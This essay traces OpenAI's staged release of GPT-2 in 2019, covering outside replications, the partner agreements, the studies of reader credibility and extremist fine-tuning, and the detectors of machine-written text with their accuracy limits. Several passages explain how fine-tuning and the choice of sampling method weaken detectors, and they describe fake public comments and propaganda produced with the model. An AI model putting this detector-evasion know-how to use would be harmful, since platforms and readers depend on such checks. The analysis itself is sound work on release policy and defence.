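Leahy held back his model even though it wrote badly, because he thought someone might start from its weights to train a better model with less computing power. He also thought that publishing it would undermine his message, and he said his main argument did not depend on how strong the model was. In at least this case, OpenAI had persuaded an outsider to respect the delay, though Leahy was unusually easy to persuade, having announced his plan more than three weeks ahead and asked for objections.

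### OpenGPT-2

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, came to the opposite conclusion. In late August, soon after OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version, they and their colleagues published the weights of their own 1.5-billion-parameter model, along with an online notebook in which anyone could generate text with it. They described the work in *OpenGPT-2*, subtitled "We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too".

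They first rebuilt the training data. Like OpenAI, they collected web pages from links that Reddit users had upvoted. They removed Wikipedia, because several tests use it, along with non-English pages, near-duplicates and very short documents, and published the result as the OpenWebTextCorpus. They then adapted the training code from Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and left its settings almost unchanged.

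They put the cost of training at about $50,000 at cloud prices, the amount Howard had estimated in February for a run without mistakes. Google supplied the computing for free, as it had for Leahy. Gokaslan and colleagues reported perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most datasets. They took these measurements themselves, and had tried several times without success to reach GPT-2's creators about the evaluation details.

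Their copy was evidently far better than Leahy's, and the borrowed settings may well be why. If so, keeping OpenAI's training code private lost much of its effect once the Grover team published theirs.

Gokaslan and colleagues gave two reasons for publishing. The first was that OpenAI's strategy relied on such models being hard to replicate, but two students with no experience in language modelling had just replicated one, so a great many others could too. The second, which Howard had also given in February, was that defenders needed the same tools.

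The first reason is weaker than it seems, because the students had two more senior co-authors and $50,000 of donated computing, and a small-time spammer would have had neither. Gokaslan and Cohen had shown that the obstacle was low, but it had still kept some people out, and publishing the weights removed it. They could have shared the weights with defenders without offering a public download.

### What other developers did

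The Grover team had already tried that narrower kind of sharing. In June 2019 it released Grover, a model that both writes and detects fake news articles. The team published the code and the smaller versions, and gave the largest, Grover-Mega, to more than 30 research teams that applied for it. Rowan Zellers, the doctoral student who led the work, defended the decision in *Why We Released Grover*, published in The Gradient.

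Zellers thought the danger was limited for now. News articles run to several paragraphs and draw on a lot of knowledge about the world, and both people and software can spot machine-written text more easily as it gets longer. A propagandist also needs articles that stay on message and have a plausible headline, date and byline, and producing them would still take a lot of work. Grover-Mega had cost only $35,000 to train, so Zellers reasoned that a serious adversary would pay for a larger model instead, and that researchers should study the available models before that happened.

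Zellers's argument was more careful than most made in February, but some evidence counted against it. His own team had found that readers could judge Grover's propaganda more plausible than human-written propaganda, and OpenAI cited the finding as a reason for caution. His point about length also doesn't cover short texts such as social media comments, which had worried Zelikman most.

He considered a compromise in which researchers could query a model but not see its weights. He rejected it because he expected it either to fail to stop misuse or to hinder research on defences. Within a year OpenAI was offering GPT-3 in roughly this way.

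Zellers acknowledged that checking every applicant took a lot of time and that his team had made up the rules by itself, so the next group with a bigger model might choose different ones. He suggested that researchers submitting a paper could show reviewers the code of a smaller model, and that the reviewers could then vote on whether to release the full weights. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded OpenAI's attempt at a gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted."

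Other developers followed OpenAI's example for a while. In May, Hugging Face, then known for its language software, released a chatbot demonstration based on GPT-2, discussed the ethics of doing so, and decided not to release the large GPT-2 model. In August, the start-up AI21 Labs released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator HAIM, noting that this matched the size of the public versions of Grover and GPT-2. OpenAI's schedule had apparently become a reference point for developers, who could see what size others considered acceptable and release nothing larger.

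In September Salesforce published CTRL, a model with 1.63 billion parameters, along with its weights. Richard Socher, who had told reporters in February that nobody needed AI to create fake news, was a co-author. Zellers had called existing generators fairly harmless partly because they were hard to control. Salesforce designed CTRL to be easier to control, with codes that let users set the style or type of text, such as a product review.

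### How much time the delay bought

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in mid-February, and the first public model of similar size and apparent quality, OpenGPT-2, came out in late August. People who could not train such a model themselves therefore waited a little over six months, which is towards the upper end of Shevlane's estimate. The wait would have been no shorter if Leahy had released his copy as planned, because it was too weak to replace the original.

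By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, none of which had published a full-sized version. Their restraint prolonged the delay as much as the difficulty of the work did. This is an encouraging sign of the field's willingness to cooperate, but it also means that a single group that disagreed could end the arrangement for everyone. OpenAI found the conversations hard to hold because they involved secret company systems and it was often unclear whom to ask.

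During the six months, researchers published tools for detecting machine-written text, and a working paper from the Thoughtful Technology Project and the University of Cambridge compared ways to release risky research. OpenAI testified in Congress about synthetic media and began working with the Partnership on AI on questions to ask before publication. But if the purpose was to let society prepare, most of the preparation was done by people who already knew about the problem. OpenAI's own timeline of the period lists no social network or news organisation that changed how it worked.

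After OpenGPT-2 appeared, OpenAI withheld the full model for about ten more weeks. The delay gave its partners time to finish their studies, but it is unlikely to have kept the technology from anyone, since anyone who wanted a model of that size could download the Brown students' copy or, from September, CTRL. In November, OpenAI acknowledged that others had released larger models since August. It said it had kept to the plan anyway to give the field "a test case of a full staged release process".

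## The partner researchers: what they were given and what they found

By August 2019 OpenAI had four partners that could study the withheld versions of GPT-2 before the public had them. Each took a different question:

- Cornell University asked how easily people fall for disinformation that a language model has written.
- The Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism (CTEC) at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies asked how terrorists and extremists could misuse the model online.
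- The University of Oregon was developing "bias probes", sets of prompts meant to bring out a model's prejudices.
- The University of Texas at Austin asked whether statistical methods can still detect GPT-2's text after someone has fine-tuned it on a specialised dataset, and whether a detector built for one model works on another.

Two of the groups brought knowledge of propaganda that OpenAI's staff lacked. Cornell's study came from Sarah Kreps, a professor of government, and CTEC's staff research extremist movements.

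### A copy or a connection

Some partners signed a non-commercial legal agreement and received the model itself. Others used what Solaiman and colleagues call a "secure sampling interface", which let them generate text from the larger versions without having the weights. A partner could have both kinds of access. OpenAI did not say publicly which partner had which.

A partner with a copy of the model can fine-tune it, inspect the probability it gives to each word, and run thousands of tests without anyone watching. OpenAI then has only the contract and the partner's own security to keep the file from spreading. A partner with a sampling interface sees only the text that comes out. That is enough to study how readers respond, but CTEC wanted to know what an extremist group could do with its own fine-tuned version, which a sampling interface can't show.

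For one of Cornell's experiments, OpenAI generated the stories itself, 300 from each of three versions of its model. This was convenient and kept the model secure, but it also meant that OpenAI supplied the material used to test its own product.

### The sharing agreement

OpenAI published a generic version of its agreement so that other laboratories could use it. The table lists the main terms, as Solaiman and colleagues summarise them, along with what each term protects and the burden it places on the partner.

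| Term | What it protects | What it costs the partner |
|---|---|---|
| The partner may use the model only for approved research, listed separately for each partner. It may not pass the model on, use it commercially, or publish derivative works without permission. | The weights, and presumably any fine-tuned versions, stay with the people who signed. | It needs permission to follow a surprising result into a new question, and other scientists cannot rerun its tests. |
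| The partner reports to OpenAI every four weeks and writes a full report at the end. | OpenAI learns of a dangerous finding early. | OpenAI also learns early of an embarrassing one. |
| The partner sends OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. | OpenAI has time to look for details that would help an abuser. | It loses a month. |
| The partner needs OpenAI's written approval to publish. OpenAI may refuse only on safety grounds. | Nobody publishes a recipe for misuse, and OpenAI has no right to block a paper for being unflattering. | OpenAI decides what counts as unsafe. |
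| OpenAI's liability is significantly limited and the partner's is unlimited. | The partner has a strong reason to guard the file. | A leak could cost it far more than the study was worth. |
| The agreement ends with the evaluation period. Either side can end it sooner with 30 days' notice. | OpenAI can withdraw the model if something goes wrong. | It may lose its subject halfway through a study. |

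The limit on the veto is a concession, since a company lending out an unreleased product could have asked for a general right of refusal. But safety and reputation are hard to separate in research on misuse. A finding that GPT-2 readily does something harmful would embarrass OpenAI most and would also be the easiest to call unsafe to publish. The summary mentions no outside arbiter for disputes, and OpenAI could block a paper by not answering, because the partner needs written approval. There is no public sign that OpenAI ever did this, but a blocked paper would not leave one.

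Unlimited liability probably had a greater effect on who could take part. A large university has lawyers to negotiate such a clause and may still refuse it. A small charity or a lone researcher could hardly sign it, and Anandkumar had said the February decision hurt these people most. Solaiman and colleagues describe the negotiations as extensive and thank prospective partners, including those who did not become partners.

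The partners' ties to OpenAI also went beyond what their contracts required. The Cornell and CTEC researchers are co-authors of OpenAI's own report on the release, and Miles Brundage of OpenAI's policy team is a co-author of the Cornell group's later paper, *All the News That’s Fit to Fabricate* (2020). That paper discloses his job and the non-disclosure agreement under which OpenAI provided early access. It also states that Kreps paid for the research from her own research funds. The work is better described as a joint study with outside experts than as an independent audit.

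### Cornell's hand-picked stories

Kreps worked with Miles McCain, founder of the organisation Politiwatch. They imagined a propagandist who writes the opening of a false story and has GPT-2 generate the rest. They used the start of a real New York Times article, about the American seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, in place of the false opening. They recruited readers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

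The first round used the 355-million-parameter version, which anyone could already download. Kreps and McCain generated 20 continuations, kept the three most convincing, and showed each of about 500 people either one of those or the original article. They reported the result in a Foreign Affairs article, which Majalla reprinted as *Not Your Father's Bots*. Between 58% and 72% of readers found the machine-written stories credible, depending on the story, compared with 83% for the real one. The three stories averaged about 66%, but OpenAI gave only the 72% figure when it cited the study in August.

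Kreps and McCain then repeated the test with the two larger versions. Readers found those hand-picked stories credible about 75% of the time, a rate statistically similar to the real article's. One story from the 774-million-parameter version scored higher than the real article.

These numbers are weaker evidence of GPT-2's quality than they seem. The methods *Appendix* (2020) to the published paper describes how the researchers threw out stories with bad grammar, factual errors or a wandering subject. It gives two examples of the errors they wanted to avoid: a congressman who chairs a committee that does not exist, and the claim that "DPRK" is the initials of Kim Jong Un's father. Both errors appear in the stories that readers saw, which the appendix reprints. A third story has an ambassador discussing "legitimate game-show celebrations". Most readers still called these texts credible. This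 suggests that many read quickly or judged the story by its opening, which a Times journalist had written.

The questionnaire also asked only whether the story was credible, not whether a person or a machine had written it. The paper's conclusion that people are "largely incapable of distinguishing" the two kinds of text is therefore an inference from similar ratings. A reader can find a clumsy story believable and still guess, if asked, that software wrote it.

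### Cornell's automated test

Hand-picking stories shows a model at its best, but someone who wants to flood a website with text will not read every item first. In October, Kreps and McCain therefore ran a second test without a human editor (the third experiment in the published paper). OpenAI generated 300 stories for each version of the model from the first sentence of the same Times article. A short program called StoryCleaner removed advertisements, invitations to subscribe and unfinished last sentences, but discarded no stories. About 200 people per version then each read a different story.

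The readers rated how believable, accurate and clear the story was, each on a scale from 1 to 4. The researchers added the three ratings and rescaled the total from a range of 3 to 12 to a range of 1 to 10, which is the same as subtracting two.

| Version | Hand-picked stories: readers who found them credible | Automated stories: mean score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 355 million | about 66% | 6.07 |
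| 774 million | about 75% | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | about 75% | 6.91 |

A score of 6.91 corresponds to an average answer of 2.97 out of 4, or roughly "somewhat believable". For the smallest of the three versions, the average was 2.69. So people found the text from all three fairly credible, and quadrupling the number of parameters raised the average answer by less than a third of a point.

The written comments help explain why. Some readers noticed that a story contradicted itself, and one pointed out that his described two nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Others praised the quotations and the detail, or thought the events were what they would expect under President Trump. Several suspected "fake news", but nobody wrote that the author might not be human. The larger models improved mainly in accuracy, but readers cared more about plausibility and tended to explain mistakes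 away.

The test included no real article for comparison, so it does not show how far 6.91 is from the score a real article would get. It also covered only one news event. The readers were better educated than Americans in general, and educated people were less credulous in the group's other data, so the wider public might have given higher scores.

### Why the last gap mattered

OpenAI wrote in November that these results made it "more inclined to release" the full model. By then the 774-million-parameter version had been public for more than two months. Withholding the full model could prevent only harm that people couldn't already do with the smaller one, and the two models differed by 0.19 points out of 10 on Cornell's measure.

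The gap was not statistically significant with 200 readers per version, but that does not prove the two models equal, and Kreps and McCain expected a larger sample to show a real difference. They also thought the full model did better at its best, because 19 readers gave it a perfect score, against 14 for the 774-million version. A difference of five readers out of 200 is weak evidence, and the researchers found no significant difference between the two full distributions of scores either. OpenAI's argument requires only that the gap be small, which it was.

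If a developer reasons this way at every step of a staged release, always comparing the next model with the last one it released, it can make a large total change through small, reasonable steps without ever asking whether the total is acceptable. With GPT-2 the total was still modest. The largest gap, 0.65 points, was between the versions that OpenAI published in May and August, and the automated test did not measure it until October. The test also does not cover uses other than news stories, or fine-tuned models.

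### Middlebury's extremist models

Alex Newhouse, Jason Blazakis and Kris McGuffie of CTEC studied fine-tuned models. They reasoned that extremists often don't need false news reports, because they want to fill video comments and forum posts with their own views to draw in recruits and signal to existing members. For that purpose, it matters more that a text sounds committed than that it is accurate.

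The team collected writings from four ideologies (white supremacism, jihadist Islamism, Marxism-Leninism and anarchism) and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-2 on each set. They generated roughly 50 passages from each model with the same neutral opening, plus several dozen with no prompt, and checked whether each model's output was consistent with the ideology it was fine-tuned on.

Nobody has a reliable way to score ideology, so the researchers used two substitutes. The first finds the words most typical of each model's output. It multiplies a word's frequency in one set of texts by a factor that shrinks as the word appears in more of the other sets, so "the" scores almost zero and a movement's favored terms score high. The second, topic clustering, uses a program to group texts by the words they share, without any information about which model wrote them. The typical words matched the source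 ideologies. One clustering method clearly separated the four groups, but with another the right-wing group did not stand out.

Both methods measure vocabulary rather than argument. The team found a passage in which the right-wing model's text attacked Christianity for several lines before returning to its usual targets, probably because one of the source manifestos repeats such arguments in order to rebut them. A word count would barely register the reversal. The team also did not test whether the texts would persuade anyone. It planned a close reading by linguists and a survey of experts and ordinary readers. Solaiman and colleagues credit CTEC with confirming that fine-tuning on narrow material makes GPT-2 seem more human, but CTEC's own chapter gives no figures for this and lists the survey as future work.

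The team also ran the texts through the online detector based on Grover, which had not been trained on these models' output. It was much less accurate on text from the fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 than on ordinary GPT-2 text, and it labelled most of the synthetic propaganda as human-written.

Grover almost never labeled human writing as fake, which gave CTEC some hope. The team argued that if such a detector flags even one or two percent of the posts from a network of accounts, investigators have reason to suspect a language model. This holds only if the false-alarm rate is well below one percent, because otherwise a network of real people would draw as many flags. A small sample can't establish that. A detector that makes no mistakes on *n* human texts may still have a true false-alarm rate of about 3/*n* (the usual 95% limit), so ruling out a rate of one percent takes around 300 human texts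 with no false alarms. CTEC described its sample as small and its results as initial.

CTEC's finding that extremist groups could fine-tune GPT-2 for propaganda seems like the kind of result that OpenAI had said could change its plan for the full model. OpenAI reported the finding plainly in its November post and released the model anyway. That decision is defensible, because anyone could already fine-tune the public versions and CTEC had not shown that the largest one was much worse. But by the same reasoning, the result counts against the earlier releases, which OpenAI had made before it had the study.

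### What the partners published later

The Cornell group posted a draft of its paper in February 2020, and the Journal of Experimental Political Science published the final version that November, a year after the full model came out. The paper added a larger experiment on whether machine-written stories change readers' opinions. The researchers took openings from articles on immigration in the Huffington Post, the Associated Press and Fox News. Readers saw the original article, a GPT-2 version, or that version with a warning that the text might be misleading or machine-written.

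In a plain-language summary, Kreps and colleagues reported that people found stories from their own political side more credible, even though the stories carried no outlet's name. After the warning, Republicans readily accepted that a Huffington Post-style story was suspect, and Democrats also found it less credible. The warning did not change Democrats' view of the Fox-style story, which they had not believed in the first place. None of the stories changed opinions on immigration.

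This last result bears directly on OpenAI's original fear, and it undercuts Kreps and McCain's warning in *Foreign Affairs* that foreign governments might soon sway readers cheaply and at high speed. But it comes from a single reading of one story, on a subject where most Americans had made up their minds. In a 2020 Brookings commentary, *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times*, the two argued that persuasion may be the wrong test, since Russia's operation in the 2016 election had aimed to harden existing views, and a propagandist can also do damage by producing so much noise that people stop listening. Their experiments measured neither effect. They approved of OpenAI's decision to delay the full model.

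Within months of GPT-3's launch, CTEC tested it for similar dangers in *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (McGuffie and Newhouse, 2020). CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, later praised the paper as a much-needed first exploration but called it "OpenAI's commissioned report", a label OpenAI had not used for any of its partners.

Much less is on record about the Oregon and Texas projects. The Register (2019) mentioned the Oregon partnership that September in an article about prejudice in language models, but OpenAI's final report has chapters only from Cornell and CTEC. It describes the other two projects as still under way, and it is unclear whether either university published its results elsewhere. OpenAI therefore released the full model with no reported findings from half of its partners. Its evidence on bias came from its own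 staff's probes, and its evidence on detecting fine-tuned text came from in-house tests and CTEC's small sample.

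## What OpenAI's follow-up reports concluded about GPT-2

OpenAI published its findings on GPT-2 in two versions of *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. The first came out in August 2019 with the 774-million-parameter model, and the second came out in November with the full model. Eight people wrote the August version, seven of them at OpenAI. For November, Solaiman and colleagues added chapters from Cornell and Middlebury, a stronger detector, and a comparison of bias in the two largest models. They also thanked Connor Leahy, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had trained their own copies of GPT-2, for comments on drafts.

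Much of the text stayed the same, but one phrase in the conclusion changed. In August the authors wrote that they had seen "minimal potential for misuse", and in November "minimal evidence of planned misuse". The August phrase was a claim about what people could do with GPT-2. OpenAI had no good way to measure that, and CTEC's extremist models soon called the claim into question. The authors did not explain the change, but the November phrase fits their evidence better because it covers only what OpenAI had noticed.

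### Watching for misuse

Solaiman and colleagues sorted the people who might misuse a language model into three tiers, by skill and resources.

| Tier | Who they are | What they might do | What OpenAI concluded in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | People with little skill or money, moved by ideology or curiosity | Feed a model hostile prompts, or corrupt the data it learns from | They talked about misuse but understood too little to attempt anything serious |
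| Middle | Programmers willing to build a malicious product | Build spam bots or generators of fake news | They could build the tools, but the immediate risk was minimal |
| High | "Advanced persistent threats", the security industry's name for skilled, well-funded groups with long-term aims, such as state-sponsored hackers | Run a long disinformation campaign | They were the most likely to have the means and the motive, and the hardest to observe |

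Even people in the lowest tier can do damage. In 2016, Twitter users bombarded Microsoft's chatbot Tay with offensive messages until it posted some itself, and Microsoft withdrew it and apologised. Once trained, GPT-2 does not learn from what people type into it, so this would not work on it, but users can still steer it with a hostile prompt.

To find out what such people were doing, OpenAI's staff monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. They also talked to security experts and to policymakers in defence and intelligence. They withheld the details of their monitoring because a forum becomes a less reliable source once its users know that someone is watching. This precaution is sensible, but it means outsiders cannot tell how many forums OpenAI covered, in which languages, or how thoroughly.

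People on the forums discussed misusing GPT-2, but OpenAI found nobody doing it. The few who announced explicit plans did not seem to have the skill or resources to carry them out, and nobody was clearly sharing malicious code. In November, OpenAI reported that some of the discussion had concerned spam and phishing, but that it had still seen no code or instructions for misuse and no actual cases.

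OpenAI attributed the forum discussion of GPT-2 to the press coverage in February, and noted that discussion had declined by the time the second version of the model came out in May. Interest therefore seems to have depended more on press coverage than on the model itself. This supports critics of the publicity, since the coverage brought GPT-2 to the attention of people who wanted to abuse it, though most of them lacked the ability.

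Programmers with moderate skills were closer to being able to misuse GPT-2. By the summer, developers had shared tools that connected it to Reddit and to the chat service Discord, where malicious groups also organise. Solaiman and colleagues thought the immediate risk was minimal because it takes time to turn such a tool into a working spam operation. However, they expected misuse to require less and less skill, so the reassuring finding about amateurs might not hold for long. Hugging Face had already got the smallest GPT-2 model running on Apple's mobile devices, and websites such as TalktoTransformer.com let people use the model without programming.

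Monitoring forums is least useful for tracking the most capable groups. An intelligence service does not discuss its plans on an anonymous message board, and a criminal gang that makes money from a spam tool has no reason to share the code. OpenAI acknowledged that state-sponsored groups were hard to observe even with expert help, and left monitoring them mostly to governments and specialist companies. It knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models, but did not name the governments or say what they used the models for. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that staged release would mainly affect people with low or moderate skills. This fits Howard's argument in February that a government could pay for its own model.

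Good uses of GPT-2 were much easier to see than harmful ones. People used it to correct grammar, write poetry, run chatbots and games, and answer medical questions, and OpenAI cited this variety as a reason to release the larger versions. But a list of visible uses tends to make a model look safer than it is, because people usually advertise useful applications and hide deceptive ones.

### Detecting machine-written text

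If platforms could reliably recognise GPT-2's writing, they could remove spam and fake comments generated by the model, and its release would be less risky. OpenAI therefore tested several kinds of detector.

The simplest detector counts the words and word pairs in a text, giving more weight to distinctive ones, as in CTEC's analysis. It then learns which counts are typical of GPT-2 and which are typical of the human-written web pages in GPT-2's training data. Half of the test texts were human-written and half were machine-written, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

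| How the program picked each word | Accuracy on the 124-million version | Accuracy on the 1.5-billion version |
|---|---|---|
| From the whole vocabulary, using the model's own probabilities | 88% | 74% |
| From the 40 likeliest words (top-k sampling) | 97% | 93% |

Text from larger models was harder to detect, as expected if they imitate human writing better. The sampling method mattered just as much. People sometimes choose unlikely words, but top-k sampling never does, which probably leaves a pattern that a simple word count can find. OpenAI had used top-k sampling for the stories it published in February, so those would have been relatively easy to detect.

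People who misuse the model can choose the sampling method. Between February and August, other researchers introduced nucleus sampling, in which the program picks each word from the smallest set of words whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, such as 90%. The set is large when many words would fit and small when only a few would. Solaiman and colleagues expected nucleus sampling to make detection harder. They also found short texts harder to classify than long ones, which makes fake comments difficult to catch.

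OpenAI also tested GPT-2 as a detector of its own text. The detector used the model to calculate a text's total probability and flagged the text according to whether that probability was above or below a threshold. Even with the full model, it detected text from top-k sampling with only 83–85% accuracy, which was worse than a detector based on word counts. When OpenAI fine-tuned the generator on Amazon reviews and left the detector unchanged, accuracy fell to 76%. An abuser who fine-tunes a model can therefore weaken a detector without knowing how the detector works.

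The best detector came out in November. OpenAI built it by fine-tuning RoBERTa, a Facebook language model better suited to classifying text than writing it, to distinguish the full GPT-2's output from human-written web pages. The detector caught about 95% of GPT-2's output. OpenAI found that it was more reliable when trained on text generated with several sampling methods. Training on a larger model's output also made it more accurate and robust. This supports critics who said defenders needed the large model, though the samples OpenAI had published in May would have been enough for this training.

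Other groups got similar results. The largest version of Grover recognised text from Grover models with 92% accuracy. Researchers who fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 to write fake Yelp and Amazon reviews could detect them with up to 97% accuracy. A team at Facebook reached 93.8%. Its detector also worked on text from models of similar size trained on similar data, but did much worse when the training data was different. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that no detector in this research had yet exceeded 99% accuracy, and that the research often assumed an adversary with limited resources.

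In one experiment, untrained readers correctly distinguished human text from machine text 54% of the time, hardly better than guessing. With GLTR, a tool that highlights how predictable each word is, their accuracy rose to 72%. Even then, they found it easier to say that a text was probably machine-written than to be confident that it was not.

### Why 95% is not enough

In August, OpenAI estimated that a detector in real use would probably need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy, rather than 95%, because most posts on most websites come from people.

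Suppose a site receives 100,000 posts, of which 1% are synthetic, and its detector is right 95% of the time on both synthetic and human posts. It flags 950 of the 1,000 synthetic posts and 4,950 of the 99,000 human posts, so only about 16% of the 5,900 flagged posts are synthetic. If half the posts were synthetic, as in OpenAI's tests of the simple detector, 95% of the flags would be correct.

| Accuracy on both kinds | Synthetic posts flagged | Human posts flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
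|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 950 | 4,950 | 16% |
| 99% | 990 | 990 | 50% |
| 99.9% | 999 | 99 | 91% |
| 99.99% | about 1,000 | about 10 | 99% |

If a share *p* of the posts is synthetic and the detector is right with probability *a*, the share of flags that are correct is *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)). When *p* is small, most flags are wrong unless *a* is very close to 1.

Whether 16% is good enough depends on how a site uses the flags. A site that deleted every flagged post would remove almost 5,000 posts written by people along with 950 synthetic ones. But if the site only used flags to pick posts for moderators to review, the detector would help a lot, because about one in six flagged posts is synthetic, compared with one in a hundred posts overall.

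A site can also judge accounts instead of single posts. If the detector's mistakes were independent, it would flag five or more of a person's ten posts only about once in 16,000 cases, while almost every machine-run account would reach that threshold. The true risk to honest users is higher because the mistakes are not independent, since someone whose style resembles GPT-2's will be flagged repeatedly.

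OpenAI wanted platforms to combine detectors with human judgement and metadata. Metadata is information about a post other than its content, such as how long the user took to write it, how many accounts share an internet address, and who is connected to whom. Suppose investigators use metadata to pick out 2,000 suspicious posts, of which 500 are synthetic. The same 95% detector then flags 475 synthetic posts and 75 human ones, so about 86% of its flags are correct. But the investigators miss the 500 synthetic posts outside the suspicious group.

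Metadata also gave Solaiman and colleagues some reason to think that GPT-2 would not change much. Large platforms already relied on it heavily to fight human-written spam and disinformation, and an operation with a hundred fake accounts looks suspicious whether a person or a model writes the posts. They did not think metadata would solve the problem, however, and they expected that more kinds of organisation would have to track it, including in education, where a teacher who receives a single essay has no network of accounts to examine.

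### Bias

OpenAI's staff tested GPT-2 for bias by giving it the beginning of a sentence, collecting at least 100 continuations and sorting them into categories. In these, criminals were mostly men, police suspects were mostly white or black, and passages about God were mostly Christian. Male victims had more often been shot, stabbed or beaten, while female victims had more often suffered sexual or domestic violence. When the staff wrote in Bangla, the model mostly continued in English or produced gibberish. The two largest versions differed significantly only in this test, where the full model produced more Bangla characters but still made little sense. Solaiman and colleagues called the tests preliminary and noted that nobody had a standard way to measure such bias.

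### Advice to other laboratories

Solaiman and colleagues made three recommendations, which barely changed between August and November. One was that the field should develop frameworks for weighing the benefits of publication against the harms, with help from people outside AI research. OpenAI had found this difficult and, after nine months, still had no framework to offer. Solaiman and colleagues could not even say how to compare two models' potential for misuse. Grover, for example, wrote believable news more reliably than GPT-2, but GPT-2 had been trained on a wider range of text and might be easier to misuse in other ways.

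They also recommended building infrastructure so that many groups could share the work of analysing risks. OpenAI had negotiated separately with each partner, which would take too long with dozens of them. The authors suggested vetting researchers once and then giving them access to several models on the same terms, much as geneticists share sensitive data. But each new partner makes a leak or a hack more likely, while keeping the number small shuts out researchers who cannot afford to train their own model. The report names both problems but does not propose how to balance them.

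The last recommendation was that laboratories talk to each other before publishing. When OpenAI announced GPT-2, it did not know whether other laboratories would soon release something similar, and afterwards it could learn little about how far most replication attempts had got. The report acknowledged that organisations have legitimate reasons to keep unpublished work private, so it recommended only that laboratories experiment with ways of communicating.

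In November OpenAI also conceded that obscurity, which protects a system only as long as outsiders do not know how it works, was no longer a valid strategy. Anyone with enough motivation and money could train a model like GPT-2, regardless of what OpenAI withheld. In August, researchers at Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times the size of OpenAI's largest. A laboratory that withholds a model only to gain time should therefore plan for when others have the same model.

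### Did the delay prevent misuse?

OpenAI saw little misuse of GPT-2 in 2019. Delaying the release may have prevented misuse, GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous, or people may have misused it without OpenAI noticing.

The delay is the least convincing explanation. OpenAI withheld only the larger versions, and from late August anyone could download the Brown students' copy of the largest. If spammers had been waiting for a good enough model, some generated spam should have appeared as better versions came out, but OpenAI had found none by November. A few months is a short test, though, and a report published alongside the full model could not cover what happened after its release.

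Hidden misuse is harder to rule out, partly because OpenAI's detection results suggest that an investigator might easily have mistaken GPT-2's writing on a social network for a person's. Successful deception also leaves less evidence than failed attempts.

In October 2019, an experiment by Max Weiss, a Harvard undergraduate, showed how this could happen. He used GPT-2 to write comments on a plan to change Idaho's Medicaid programme, which provides health insurance for people on low incomes. He submitted 1,001 of them to a federal website, where they made up more than half of the comments on the plan. When he tested whether people could tell such comments from real ones, they did no better than chance. Weiss later withdrew the comments and described the experiment in the journal *Technology Science*.

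This was very close to what Zelikman had feared in February, when he wrote about the fake comments on net neutrality. A single student did it before OpenAI released the full model. However, Weiss was a researcher who disclosed his work, so his experiment shows that this was possible but doesn't show how often people did it maliciously. Nobody appears to have publicly traced a large deception campaign to GPT-2. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked what impact the model had turned out to have and answered "nothing".

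The evidence suggests that GPT-2 posed little danger in the hands of the amateurs OpenAI could watch, who had the smaller versions for months and did little with them. The lack of visible misuse is very weak evidence about the danger from governments and organised criminals, because OpenAI probably would not have noticed what they did.

### The dispute of 2025

OpenAI later gave a different explanation of its caution. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company wrote that it used to expect AI systems to go suddenly from toy problems to changing the world, with the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning a system that can do any mental work as well as a person. If AGI arrives this way, a developer can only practise for it by treating today's systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", which OpenAI said it had done with GPT-2. It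 now expected progress to be gradual, so it had adopted iterative deployment, in which it releases a system, learns from how people use it, and applies the lessons to the next one.

OpenAI seems to have edited this passage after publishing it. Mowshowitz quoted a version in which the caution was "disproportionate" and OpenAI "didn't release" GPT-2. In the current text, the caution is "outsized" and OpenAI "initially didn't release" the model, which is closer to what happened.

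Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, had helped write both the February announcement and the follow-up reports. On X, he praised most of the document but said its account of GPT-2 was wrong (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one, so he thought the release "was 100% consistent" with iterative deployment and had foreshadowed it. He said none of the caution had depended on expecting AGI to arrive suddenly.

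The record from 2019 mostly supports Brundage's account. OpenAI justified its caution by citing fake news, spam and impersonation, which are concerns that don't depend on a theory of how AGI will arrive. From May onwards, it released one version, watched how people used it, and reported before releasing the next. The account fits February less well, because OpenAI had not yet promised any further release.

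OpenAI's later explanation also has some basis, since the senior staff member whom Shevlane calls Cameron did see the decision partly as practice for more powerful models. But practising early makes sense whether progress is sudden or gradual, because a laboratory still benefits from having rehearsed if models become a little more dangerous each year.

Brundage was more worried about the passage's implications for the future than about its account of history. He thought it set up a burden of proof in which concerns are treated as alarmist and a company needs "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before it holds anything back. He called this "a very dangerous mentality" for advanced AI. OpenAI's document does not state this rule, and it says some future risks may be unacceptable. But describing GPT-2 as a case of too much caution makes the next delay harder to defend, especially since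 the strongest evidence about misuse usually arrives after a release.

Jack Clark, who by then worked at OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, described the opposite danger in his 2024 essay on GPT-2. In a passage that Willison quotes, he wrote that people can foresee a risk without knowing its timing, scale or severity. This is a serious problem when they use the risk to justify a policy today. Clark had been an early supporter of government regulation of large models, and he warned that governments rarely give back powers. A company's delay is easier to reverse, and OpenAI ended its own in under nine months.

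Mowshowitz thought that OpenAI's concerns looked silly only in hindsight. The critics in 2019 had wanted the full weights immediately, when nobody knew what people would do with them. He argued that iterative deployment is meant to find this out while the developer can still switch the system off, and that it works only if the developer is prepared to stop. He gave OpenAI too much credit in thinking it had done this with GPT-2, because it published weights at every step and could not have switched those off.

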